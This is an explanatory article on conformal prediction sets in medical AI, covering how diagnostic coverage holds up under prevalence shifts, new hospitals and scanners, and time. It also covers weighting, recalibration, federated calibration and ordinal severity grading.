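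Romano and colleagues note that US law sometimes bars decision makers from knowing or using a protected attribute such as race or sex. They argue that ignoring these attributes does not prevent discrimination, and they wrote in 2019 that doctors routinely used race in diagnosis and prescribing. Their argument doesn't settle whether a hospital may let a patient's race change the list of diagnoses. Whether it may use the same records to check coverage by group is a separate question, because the check need not change any patient's list. A hospital that doesn't record group membership cannot make that check.

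## What happens when the disease is more or less common than in the calibration data?

Coverage can also fail when the mix of diagnoses changes. A hospital might calibrate a skin-lesion program in a referral clinic, where many patients have cancer, and then use it for screening, where few do. A pandemic can change the mix within weeks. Si, Park and colleagues (2023) write in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* that curated datasets often contain equal numbers of each diagnosis, which is rare among real patients. Research on medical imaging often overlooks the problem, according to *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025).

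In a prevalence shift, or label shift, the diagnoses become more or less common but each disease keeps looking the same. If P describes the calibration patients and Q the new ones, then

Q(y) ≠ P(y), but Q(x | y) = P(x | y)

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, consider this a reasonable assumption in medicine because diseases cause symptoms. An influenza epidemic increases the number of patients with influenza but need not change their symptoms. Some studies use the term "label shift" more loosely. In their lung cancer audit, Li and colleagues apply it to any difference in death rates between two groups of patients, without assuming that the patients who died were alike in both groups.

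### How the average moves

Suppose 10% of a clinic's calibration patients have a malignant lesion, and the clinic's lists include the true diagnosis for 98% of benign cases and 70% of malignant ones. Overall coverage is 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 70% = 95.2%, just above a 95% target. If the share of malignant cases rises to 40%, coverage falls to 86.8%, even though the model and threshold haven't changed.

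| Malignant cases | Overall coverage | Cancers missing from the list, per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.4% | 6 |
| 10% | 95.2% | 30 |
| 40% | 86.8% | 120 |

In a screening programme with 2% malignancy prevalence, overall coverage is higher than at the clinic, but a patient with cancer still has a 30% chance of getting a prediction set that omits cancer.

With two diagnoses, the change in overall coverage is the change in prevalence multiplied by the difference in coverage between the diagnoses, here 0.30 × 28 = 8.4 percentage points. A shift in prevalence therefore has little effect on overall coverage if the lists cover both diagnoses about equally well. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that this is to be expected when a model separates the classes almost perfectly.

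Mehrtens and colleagues showed the effect with their tumour detector for tissue slides. They calibrated it on 1,000 small image patches, repeating this ten times for each of five trained networks, and coverage met the target on ordinary test patches. Coverage fell below the target when they resampled the same test patches to change the balance of tumour and normal tissue. The scanners, staining and hospitals were unchanged, so the new balance alone caused the failure. They show the result as a curve, so the size of the shortfall is hard to judge.

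Hospitals that know the new prevalence, for example from past years' patient records, are advised to resample or weight the calibration cases to match it.

### Weighting the calibration cases

Podkopaev and Ramdas worked out how to do the weighting without losing the guarantee. Each calibration case gets a weight that depends only on its diagnosis:

w(y) = new prevalence of y / old prevalence of y

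When the prevalence of malignancy rises from 10% to 40%, each malignant calibration case gets a weight of 0.40/0.10 = 4, and each benign case gets 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. With 500 calibration patients, the 50 malignant cases have a total weight of 200 and the 450 benign cases have a total of 300, so malignant cases carry 40% of the weight, matching the new prevalence.

The clinic then sorts the scores as usual, but adds up weights instead of counting cases. The threshold for a candidate diagnosis *y* is the smallest score *t* for which

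(weight of calibration cases with scores up to t) / (weight of all calibration cases + w(y)) ≥ 1 − α

The extra w(y) stands for the new patient, like the "+ 1" in the standard formula. This weight depends on the candidate diagnosis, so benign and malignant get slightly different thresholds.

At the old threshold, the covered cases have a total weight of 0.98 × 300 + 0.70 × 200 = 434 out of 500, so the lists would cover 86.8% of the clinic's new patients. To reach 95%, the threshold must rise until the covered cases have a total weight of about 475, for example by covering 99% of benign cases and 89% of malignant ones.

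The proof adapts the earlier ranking argument. Suppose we see all 501 cases, including the new patient's, without knowing which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, a malignant case is six times as likely to be new as a benign one, because 4/0.67 = 6. The weights account for this difference, so if they are correct, coverage is at least 1 − α for a calibration set of any size.

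The threshold becomes less stable because 50 patients now carry 40% of the weight. By a standard approximation, it varies about as much as a threshold based on 250 unweighted cases.

Weighting restores only average coverage across all patients, and it can reduce coverage for those with the disease when the disease becomes rarer. If a model is calibrated at a referral clinic where 40% of cases are malignant and then used in a screening programme where 2% are, the malignant calibration cases lose almost all their weight. If those cases also have the worse scores, the threshold falls and the prediction sets omit more cancers than they would without weighting. A screening programme should not rely on weighting alone.

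### Estimating the new prevalence

Hospitals often don't know the new prevalence, but they can estimate it from new, undiagnosed cases. Zachary Lipton and colleagues introduced the usual method in 2018. It uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to patients with each true diagnosis.

Suppose that, among the calibration patients, the classifier called 80% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones malignant. If it calls 38% of the new cases malignant, the new prevalence π must satisfy 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.38, so

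π = (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.40

With more diagnoses, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. It has a unique solution only if the classifier's outputs distinguish the diagnoses. Every diagnosis among the new patients must also occur in the old data.

Both the confusion matrix and the share of new cases called malignant are estimated from limited samples, and the division enlarges their errors. In this example, an error of two percentage points in the share called malignant changes the estimated prevalence by about three points. If the classifier called 30% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones malignant, the same error would change it by 20 points. In a screening programme with 2% malignancy, the first classifier would call 11.4% of cases malignant, so a hospital that had overestimated the false-positive rate as 12% would get a prevalence estimate below zero.

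When the weights are estimated, Podkopaev and Ramdas can prove the coverage guarantee only as the number of samples used for the estimate approaches infinity. They tested the method on simulated data and on ratings of white wines. Ordinary sets fell short of the target coverage. Sets with the true weights came close to it, and sets with estimated weights did slightly worse than those with the true weights.

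Si and colleagues account for the estimation error. They put a confidence interval around every entry in the confusion matrix and around the share of new cases given each label, which makes six intervals for two diagnoses and 42 for six. They use the equations to turn these intervals into a range for each weight, then choose a threshold that is safe for any weights in those ranges. Like Vovk's guarantee, theirs holds with high probability for the hospital's own threshold, but it applies to the new patients.

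Two of their five 2023 tests used medical data. In a heart-disease survey, the rarer class rose from 6% to 36.4%. In chest X-rays with six possible findings, one finding rose from 4.5% to 44.5%. Their method met its guarantee in both tests. A version that treated the estimated weights as exact failed to meet it on the heart data, although a threshold can fail this strict test and still have adequate coverage on average. The intervals around the weights make the prediction sets larger, especially when the shift is small and data are limited. The heart test used 42,000 labelled and 42,000 unlabelled cases, far more than most hospitals could collect.

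Results from chemistry are mixed. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports that estimated weights recovered the lost coverage. *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that every method tested lost some coverage under stronger shifts, because the weights were only estimates.

### Separate thresholds need no weights

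Class-conditional sets, which have a separate threshold for each diagnosis, avoid the estimation problem. If coverage is at least 90% for benign cases and at least 90% for malignant ones, it is at least 90% for any mixture of the two:

overall coverage = Σ Q(y) × (coverage for diagnosis y) ≥ 1 − α

Coverage for each diagnosis doesn't depend on how common it is, as long as the disease looks the same, so the hospital doesn't need to know Q. In a controlled test in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that coverage stayed close to the target for every class when only prevalence changed.

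In simulations with about 350 calibration cases, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that class-conditional sets were larger than ordinary ones when the class proportions stayed the same. After a shift, they were about as large as sets with the correct weights. With about 100 calibration cases, the class-conditional sets were larger, because each threshold was based on few cases. A hospital with enough cases of each diagnosis is better off using a separate threshold for each one, since this also protects patients with a disease that becomes rarer.

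A clinician can't read a list the same way at every prevalence, even when coverage for each diagnosis is unchanged. Suppose 80% of patients with benign disease and 10% of patients with cancer get the list {benign}. Of the patients with that list, 1.4% have cancer when prevalence is 10%, and 7.7% do when it is 40%.

### When the disease does not look the same

Weights and separate thresholds both depend on each disease looking the same as it did in the calibration data, but when prevalence changes, appearance often changes too. Referral clinics see more advanced disease, while screening finds more early and borderline cases. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that many diseases lie on a continuum, and that tests most often misclassify people near the cutoff between sick and healthy. A test developed in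 hospital therefore typically detects a smaller share of sick people when doctors use it for screening in primary care.

They give a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a hospital study that compares clear cases of infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test detects 97% of infections and correctly rules out infection in 97% of the other patients. In the general population, it detects 72% of infections and correctly rules out infection in 92% of uninfected people. If a prediction set included "infection" exactly when this test was positive, its coverage for infected patients would fall from 97% to 72%. A separate threshold calibrated in the hospital would not prevent that.

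The estimated prevalence might not reveal the problem either. If 10% of the general population is infected, 14.4% of the population tests positive. Using the hospital's error rates, the confusion-matrix method would estimate a prevalence of 12%, which is close to the true 10% even though the test misses more than a quarter of infections.

The medical evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that such changes are common. In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, Lu, Li and Evans (2025) trained models on patients from one country and tested them on patients from another. Across their five datasets, 16% to 61% of patients had dengue. They matched the patients' ages where needed, then corrected the predicted probabilities with the ratio of new to old prevalence. Even with the true prevalence, the correction improved the fit in only 20 of 28 pairings.

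They also tried to estimate the prevalence. The confusion-matrix method did worst, with several estimates below 0 or above 1. Averaging the model's uncorrected probabilities did best, though no method was consistently reliable. The study tested probabilities rather than prediction sets, but weighted sets need the same prevalence estimates.

How the datasets were assembled may explain some of these failures. The Vietnamese study enrolled children within 72 hours of their first symptoms, while the Philippine study enrolled patients of all ages with up to 21 days of fever and a suspected bloodstream infection. "Not dengue" therefore covered different illnesses in the two studies. Many diagnostic tasks have a similar catch-all label, and the illnesses it covers can differ between clinics even if the named disease looks the same.

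*COMPASS* (2025) tested class weights on stained tissue slides and skin lesions, but it predicted ranges for measurements taken from the outlined images, not lists of diagnoses. After a deliberate change in the mix of cases, methods without weights missed the coverage target on the tissue slides, and methods with class weights missed it on the skin lesions.

Separate thresholds have also missed their coverage target. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied them to pancreatic cancer subtypes in a new group of patients, and coverage was 84.7% against a 95% target, with or without weights. The sets averaged slightly less than one label, so their coverage could hardly exceed the classifier's accuracy. The model seemed more reliable on the patients used to set the thresholds than it was on the new ones.

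### What unlabelled cases cannot show

Collecting more undiagnosed cases doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a screening programme's photographs include many odd-looking lesions that the model classifies as benign. The lesions could be unusual moles or early melanomas, and the photographs would be the same either way. If they are melanomas, the melanoma threshold has to rise to cover them. Han and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any method whose new cases are all undiagnosed must either miss the target if the lesions are melanomas or make the lists longer than necessary if they are moles.

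*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives a minimum coverage that holds if the appearance of each class (here, each disease) changes by no more than an assumed limit. The method reduced the loss of coverage on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, but made the prediction sets larger. A hospital would still have to justify the limit it chose.

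Han and colleagues instead recommend a labelled audit, in which the hospital confirms the diagnoses of some new patients and uses their scores to set a threshold for each diagnosis. With two diagnoses, their formula requires at least 42 confirmed cases of each to set finite thresholds that give 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% for both. If 2% of patients have cancer, a screening programme would have to follow about 2,100 patients to a final diagnosis to find 42 cancers.

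## Does coverage survive a new hospital, a new scanner or the passing of time?

When a hospital adopts a model calibrated elsewhere, more than the prevalence of the disease usually changes. The scanner, the staining of the slides, the ages of the patients and the tests on record may all differ. Covariate shift is the case in which the patients or images change but the link from image to diagnosis stays the same. With P for the calibration patients and Q for the new ones,

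Q(x) ≠ P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x)

In practice, a change of hospital, scanner or time period rarely fits this definition exactly. In most published tests, coverage fell after the change, sometimes slightly and sometimes severely, and recalibrating on local cases restored average coverage.

### Moving the sets without recalibrating

Mehrtens and colleagues trained their tumour detector on lymph-node slides from three clinics and kept slides from two others for testing. Coverage met the target on new images from the first three clinics and fell below it at the other two. It returned to the target after they recalibrated on 1,000 images from the new clinics. They report the result only as a curve. The clinics differed in several ways at once, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

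An older study of prostate biopsies tested the effect of changing only the scanner. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) used 449 slides that were each scanned on two scanners. When the model had trained on images from the same scanner, the prediction sets' errors stayed within the target rate. When it had trained on images from the other scanner, the sets missed too many diagnoses at every target level, although the tissue and the labels were identical. The sets also failed on 330 slides from another laboratory in Stockholm and 1,220 from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway.

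The same study included 179 biopsies with rare tissue types, such as harmless growths that look like cancer. With a 99.9% target, 80% of them got the set {benign, cancer}, which sends the slide to a pathologist. The sets missed the true label for three biopsies, while the model without sets got 44 wrong. That is a miss rate of 1.7%, far above the 0.1% allowed. The study also had too few calibration cases for this target. Setting a separate 99.9% threshold for each label needs at least 999 cases of each, and the study had 471 benign and 366 cancerous ones.

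Newer studies of eye images show how much coverage depends on the new dataset. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, calibrated prediction sets on 366 photographs from an Indian eye hospital. On 1,744 photographs from the Messidor-2 collection, one model's APS sets covered 63.2% of patients at a 90% target and 71.4% at a 95% target. The two collections have a broadly similar mix of grades, so differences in cameras, patients or graders probably explain more of the gap than prevalence does. In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, a study of retinal OCT scans (cross-sectional images made with light), the same basic network with the same thresholds had coverage of 91.9% on one new dataset and 85.4% on another.

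### The kidney disease study

Coverage fell furthest in a small study of chronic kidney disease. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers on records from a hospital in India and calibrated them on 60 patients. At a 90% target, coverage was 80% to 98% on 61 other patients from the same hospital, but 21% to 25% on 97 patients from a Boston hospital.

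Several causes are mixed here:

- 62.5% of the Indian patients had the disease, against 23.7% of the Boston patients.
- Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian patients.
- The Indian records carried a diagnosis, while in Boston Eniolade defined the disease by a kidney function estimate from the first admission.
- The models could hardly tell sick from healthy in Boston. Their AUROC, the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher risk than a random healthy one, was 0.48 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing.

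One model, a logistic regression, gave every Boston patient exactly one label, and that label was correct for 23.7% of them. Labelling everyone as diseased would give the same coverage, and the model's very large calibration error is consistent with its having done so. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test, and it can't show how far coverage would fall in an ordinary move. It does show that sets can miss the true label more often without getting larger. None of the five models gave any Boston patient both labels, so a clinician would have seen only confident-looking single labels and some empty sets.

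### The passing of time

Fewer studies have directly tested whether coverage survives the passing of time. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) applied models trained on people who joined a study in 2004 and 2005 to people who joined between 2010 and 2021. The models still ranked patients well (AUROC 0.87), but their probabilities no longer matched the outcomes, partly because the share who developed Alzheimer's had fallen from 50.6% to 17.8%. The paper checked the coverage of its prediction sets on random splits of the data, which does not test whether a threshold set on earlier patients keeps its coverage for later ones.

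### When the average across hospitals looks fine

Calibrating on several hospitals can keep average coverage close to the target. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths among 106,488 intensive-care patients at 82 US hospitals, always using different hospitals for training, calibration and testing. One model had 89.5% coverage at a 90% target. But as with other rare outcomes, the errors fell on the smaller class, and the model's sets included "death" for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Setting separate thresholds by risk and outcome raised that figure to 90.8%, but the sets for 63.7% of patients then included both outcomes.

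You et al. also tried separate thresholds for patients with and without a certain measurement on record, such as urine output. When the test hospitals were pooled, this brought coverage in the two groups 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points closer to the target, depending on the model. When coverage was measured within each hospital, the improvement was less than half a point, and for one model coverage moved slightly further from the target.

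An invented example of theirs, with two hospitals and two equal groups of patients, shows how a pooled figure can hide errors within hospitals:

| | Measurement recorded | Measurement missing |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 80% | 100% |
| Second hospital | 100% | 80% |

Coverage averages 90% for each group and each hospital, but one group in each hospital is ten points short. Pooling lets the shortfall at one hospital cancel the excess at the other. In the real data, this cancellation accounted for most of the lost gain for two of the three models. For the third, the gain became a loss because pooling gives a hospital more weight for a patient group that is common there. A vendor's coverage figure from twenty hospitals is therefore weak evidence of coverage at a twenty-first, or even at any one of the twenty.

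### Weighting calibration patients by how much they resemble the new ones

If the shift is a covariate shift, weights can correct it, much as prevalence weights do when only the mix of diagnoses changes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration patient a weight that depends on their data *x* instead of their diagnosis:

w(x) = density of x among new patients / density of x among calibration patients

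As with prevalence weights, the threshold is the smallest score at which the calibration patients up to that score carry at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new patient's own w(x). Coverage is at least 1 − α if the weights are right and two assumptions hold. The probability of each diagnosis given the data must be the same in both places, and every kind of new patient must also occur among the old ones. A new scanner can break the second assumption if its images look like nothing in the calibration set. A rise in prevalence that isn't visible in the images breaks the first, because the same image then carries a higher risk of disease.

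Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Unweighted intervals covered 90.2% of the original test cases, but only 82.2% after the researchers resampled the test data to create a shift. With the true weights, intervals covered 90.8% of the shifted cases, though coverage varied more from one calibration to the next.

It varies more because a few patients carry most of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

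n̂ = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Suppose 10 of 100 calibration patients are over 75, compared with 55% of patients at the new hospital. Each older calibration patient gets a weight of 0.55/0.10 = 5.5 and each younger one 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 325, so the effective sample size n̂ is 100²/325, or about 31. The threshold is therefore about as unstable as one based on 31 unweighted patients.

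Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, works out how reliable one such calibration is. The reliability depends on how much the weights vary overall and on the average weight among the share α of new patients with the largest weights, rather than on the single largest possible weight.

A new patient who is very unlike the calibration patients gets a list of every diagnosis. With a 90% target and 99 calibration patients whose weights add up to 99, this happens whenever the new patient's weight is above 11. Listing every diagnosis is sensible for such a patient, but the method becomes useless when most patients are like that.

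### Moving a model without new labels

The weights need no diagnoses from the new hospital, only patient data. Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, used this to move models between US intensive-care units. They trained a second classifier to guess which of two hospitals a patient came from. If it gives a patient a probability *p* of coming from the new hospital, the weight is

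w(x) = p / (1 − p) × (old patients / new patients)

They then compared plain and weighted sets for pairs of hospitals at a 90% target:

| Task | Missed the target, plain | Missed the target, weighted | Average size, plain | Average size, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% | 5% | 1.31 labels | 1.64 labels |
| Eight conditions | 78% | 27% | 4.85 labels | 6.81 labels |
| Remaining days in intensive care | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

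Tuwani and Beam conclude that covariate shift explains most of the difference between hospitals. The table doesn't establish this, because longer lists raise coverage whatever the cause of the shortfall. For predictions of death, the lists averaged 1.64 labels, so at least 64% of patients got both "dies" and "survives". The ranges for remaining days became more than four times as wide.

If any measured coverage under 90% counts as a failure, plain sets would fail in nearly half the comparisons even without a shift, because coverage varies around the target by chance. The size of the shortfall is therefore more informative than the number of failures, and it reached 30 percentage points for some pairs. For the same reason, a method that falls below 90% in only 5% of comparisons is probably producing larger sets than necessary.

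The hospitals differed too much for the weights to work well. The second classifier told hospitals apart with an average AUROC of 0.94, which suggests that many patients at one hospital had few similar patients at the other. In the pancreatic cancer study, *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, weighting made no difference to coverage.

### Recalibrating on local cases

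Local calibration is the most dependable repair, because it makes the calibration patients and the new patients exchangeable again, whatever changed. It worked for the lymph-node slides and for the white blood cell classifier of Mehmood and colleagues, who recalibrated on 1,000 images from an outside collection and tested on another 1,000. Coverage was 90.2% at a 90% target and 94.6% at a 95% target, differences small enough to be due to chance.

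Recalibrating on local cases makes the lists longer. In the OCT study, one network had 75.4% coverage on the harder of two new datasets, and 94.8% of its lists contained a single diagnosis. These short lists looked more useful than they were, because about a quarter of all the lists left out the correct diagnosis. After calibration on a tenth of the local cases, coverage rose to 95.4%, but only 20.7% of the lists contained a single diagnosis.

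Recalibration doesn't improve the model either. In the kidney study, 76.3% of the Boston patients were healthy, so an uninformative model could list "healthy" for everyone and reach 76.3% coverage. To reach 90%, it would also have to list "disease" for 58% of patients, chosen roughly at random. A hospital with such a model needs a better one or the missing inputs.

Coverage can also remain uneven after calibration. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) used lymph-node images from the same public collection as Mehrtens and colleagues. Ordinary conformal sets reached 90% coverage on average but fell well short on images where the old model was unreliable, as measured by its accuracy on the 50 most similar images. The paper's own method made coverage more even, with sets of about the same size.

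### Updating the threshold after every patient

A hospital that recalibrates once can drift away from its threshold again. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method for this in 2021, adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the miscoverage rate after each patient:

next rate = current rate + γ × (α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the list left out the true diagnosis and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next list longer or leaves it unchanged. A hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss, and the rate holds steady when one list in ten is a miss.

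This works for any sequence of patients, however they change. If the working rate falls below zero, the method lists every diagnosis and can't miss, so the rate climbs again. If the rate rises above one, the lists are empty and every patient is a miss, so it drops. The long-run share of misses therefore approaches α. If the rate starts at 0.10, the share after *T* patients is within (0.9 + γ)/(γT) of α. With γ = 0.01, that is 9 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 0.9 after 10,000. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the lists vary more in length from patient to patient.

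The method needs the true diagnosis soon after each prediction. This is realistic in intensive care, where the outcome may be known within days, but often not in a skin clinic, where patients whose list is {benign} may never have a biopsy. If the clinic counts all of those lists as correct, missed melanomas will raise the measured coverage rate and the method will shorten the lists.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested adaptive updating on a sudden change, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using a business's supply-chain records rather than patient data. On the three tasks where ordinary sets had failed worst, updating raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points. But on one of these tasks the sets grew to include at least 74% of the 459 possible labels, and Lee considers the sets still usable on only one of the three.

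### Calibrating across hospitals that can't share data

Small hospitals often have too few cases to calibrate alone, and privacy rules can stop them from pooling records. In federated calibration, each hospital keeps its patients' data and sends only scores, or summaries of those scores, to a central server. *FedCF* (2025) describes the basic version, which Charles Lu and colleagues published in 2023. That version guarantees the target coverage for a patient drawn from the mixture of all the hospitals, with each hospital weighted roughly by its number of calibration cases, so coverage at any one hospital may fall below the target.

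Shahid (2026), in *When Average Calibration Fails*, measured the consequences on brain scans from 20 institutions. The task was to outline tumours, so the target was to miss no more than 10% of the tumour on average instead of a share of diagnoses. Shahid compared several ways to set the threshold:

| Threshold | Institutions over the 10% limit | Worst institution | Marked volume relative to the tumour |
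|---|---|---|---|
| One, from pooled cases | 8.0 of 20 | 17.8% | 1.5 times |
| Each institution's own | 1.3 of 20 | 11.1% | 83 times |
| Plain average of the institutions' own | 1.7 of 20 | 11.3% | 2.3 times |
| Blend of own and pooled results | 2.7 of 20 | 12.5% | 2.0 times |

(The counts are averages over three random splits.)

Institutions with a handful of calibration cases could not calibrate alone. With five cases, the small-sample correction is 1/6, already more than the 10% allowed, so the method has to mark the whole scan as tumour. The pooled threshold failed because it limits the average error across patients, most of whom come from large institutions. Even so, it missed 15.0% of the tumour at an institution with 382 patients, 30% of the total.

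Shahid proposed the blend, but the plain average did about as well and needs only one number from each institution. It does not guarantee coverage at any single hospital. Some of the small institutions had only a few test scans, so part of the difference between methods may be noise.

Other methods are designed to give stronger guarantees. In *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026), each site sends compact summaries of its scores to a server, which merges them to target coverage in named groups that may overlap. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) gives each participant its own guarantee by weighting the other participants' cases to account for how they differ from its own. This takes a single round of communication, but the weights depend on the same kind of density estimates that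 gave Tuwani and Beam such long lists.

### Can a hospital notice the problem in time?

Shift detectors compare incoming data with the calibration data and raise an alarm when the two differ. They don't need any diagnoses to do this, but their alarms may not show how much coverage has been lost. In Lee's pandemic study, eight models faced the same change in the same business, and their coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Three standard detectors flagged all eight, but the strength of their signals had almost no relation to the loss of coverage, with correlations of at most 0.19.

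Part of the reason may be that each task had more than 70,000 records, enough for a test to pick up differences too small to matter. For one detector, Lee also counted values far below the conventional alarm level. Lee proposes looking at the model instead. Coverage tended to fall most where one input accounted for more than about 40% of the model's predictions. This pattern held for one family of models built from decision trees, but only weakly for neural networks, which most medical imaging uses.

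Olsson and colleagues had more encouraging results with small samples. Their test compared the conformal predictions for the calibration biopsies with those for the new ones. It needed 49 biopsies to detect the change of scanner, 10 to detect the change of both laboratory and scanner in Stockholm, and 12 for the Stavanger slides. But the test detects any difference between the two sets of predictions, so a positive result doesn't show that coverage has fallen at the target the hospital uses.

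A hospital can check coverage directly by confirming the diagnosis of some new patients and counting how many lists missed it. Suppose it checks 100 patients and raises an alarm at 16 or more misses. If coverage is really 90%, this rule gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 80%, the rule detects the fall about 87% of the time. With 50 patients and an alarm at 10 or more misses, the hospital would detect the same fall only 56% of the time. A collapse like the one in the kidney study would show up within the first ten patients.

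It is therefore sensible for a new hospital to run the software first without acting on its lists, until it has about a hundred confirmed cases to check coverage with. If the check fails, the hospital can use the same cases to recalibrate, but it then needs further cases to test the new threshold. The patients should be a random sample, because if doctors confirm only the suspicious cases, the hospital will not find the reassuring lists that left out the true diagnosis.

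A hundred patients are enough to check average coverage, but checking coverage for a rare disease such as melanoma takes thousands, because few of them will have it. A hospital can speed this up by testing the model on stored images from past melanoma patients, provided the images came from the scanner it uses now.

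## How are sets built for ordered grades of severity?

Many diagnoses are grades on an ordered scale. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) through mild, moderate and severe to 4 (proliferative), the stage at which fragile new blood vessels grow. LAC, APS and RAPS don't use this order, so they can return a set such as {moderate, proliferative} that skips severe.

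A set that skips a grade is hard to act on. The two grades it includes may call for different care, and a doctor has little reason to rule out severe disease when the model cannot distinguish the grade below it from the grade above it. The set also looks more certain than it is, because it contains two grades, like {moderate, severe}, but spans three. Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, make this point with survival forecasts for advanced melanoma. If some doctors expect less than a year and others more than five, a set with only those two categories does not show how far apart the opinions are.

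An ordinal prediction set avoids gaps because it is always an unbroken run of grades, such as {1, 2, 3}.

### Growing a run of grades

Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022), in *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, build the run in three steps:

1. Start with the most probable grade.
2. Compare the grades just below and just above the run, and add the more probable one.
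3. Repeat step 2 until the probabilities in the run add up to a required sum.

Suppose a model gives grades 0 to 4 probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.25, and the required sum is 0.65. An unordered method adds the most probable grades first, wherever they are on the scale:

| Step | Unordered method adds | Sum | Ordinal method adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grade 2 | 0.45 | Grade 2 | 0.45 |
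| 2 | Grade 4 | 0.70 | Grade 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | (finished) | | Grade 3 | 0.70 |

The unordered method returns {2, 4} and the ordinal one {1, 2, 3}.

With 99 calibration patients and a 90% target, the hospital sets the required sum to the smallest value at which the runs include the true grade for at least 90 of them. Raising the sum can add grades to a run but never remove one, so each patient has a single value of the sum at which the true grade enters the run. That value is the patient's nonconformity score, and the usual coverage guarantee follows.

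In this example, the ordinal set is one grade longer than the unordered set, yet it leaves out proliferative disease, which has a probability of 0.25. The run {2, 3, 4} is the same length as {1, 2, 3} and has a total probability of 0.80, but the method never reaches it because grade 1 is more probable than grade 3. A hospital could instead fill the gap in the unordered set, which also gives {2, 3, 4}. Filling gaps only adds grades, so it can't reduce coverage.

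### The spinal stenosis study

Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz tested their method on MRI exams of 409 patients. An existing network graded stenosis, a narrowing that can press on the nerves, as none, mild, moderate or severe at up to 18 sites per patient. They compared the resulting 6,093 gradings with grades extracted automatically from radiologists' reports. They calibrated on 5% of the patients, or about 20, and repeated this 100 times.

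At a 90% target, coverage averaged 90.1% and the average set contained 1.28 grades. Coverage varied more between splits than it would with about 300 independent gradings (a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points instead of 1.7), probably because gradings from the same patient resemble each other.

LAC did equally well, with 90.0% coverage and the same average set size. The two methods almost always returned identical sets because this network's probabilities rarely had two peaks. The study therefore shows that requiring each set to contain consecutive grades did not worsen coverage or set size, but it could not show a benefit.

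Coverage was lower for mild and moderate stenosis than for no stenosis or severe stenosis. It also fell from 98.6% at the highest disc, where stenosis was rare, to 83.2% at the second-lowest disc, where stenosis was worst on average.

The researchers also checked whether large sets could help identify problem scans. Among the 70 patients with the largest average set size, they found 17 with significant anomalies: 11 had artifacts from metal implants, four had motion artifacts, one had a large tumour and one had a severe congenital abnormality. A random sample of 70 patients had five anomalies, all from metal implants. Large sets were a useful warning, but 53 of the 70 flagged patients had no such anomaly, so most of the flagged scans were presumably just hard to grade.

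### What the unbroken run costs and gains

Gaps are more common in diabetic retinopathy. *Effect of Data Augmentation on Conformal Prediction for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) still uses an unordered rule. Hasan and colleagues compared unordered sets with sets of consecutive grades built outward from the most probable one. Of the unordered sets, 3% to 13% had a gap on photographs from the hospital used for calibration, and 4% to 22% had one on 455 photographs from IDRiD, a collection from another Indian clinic.

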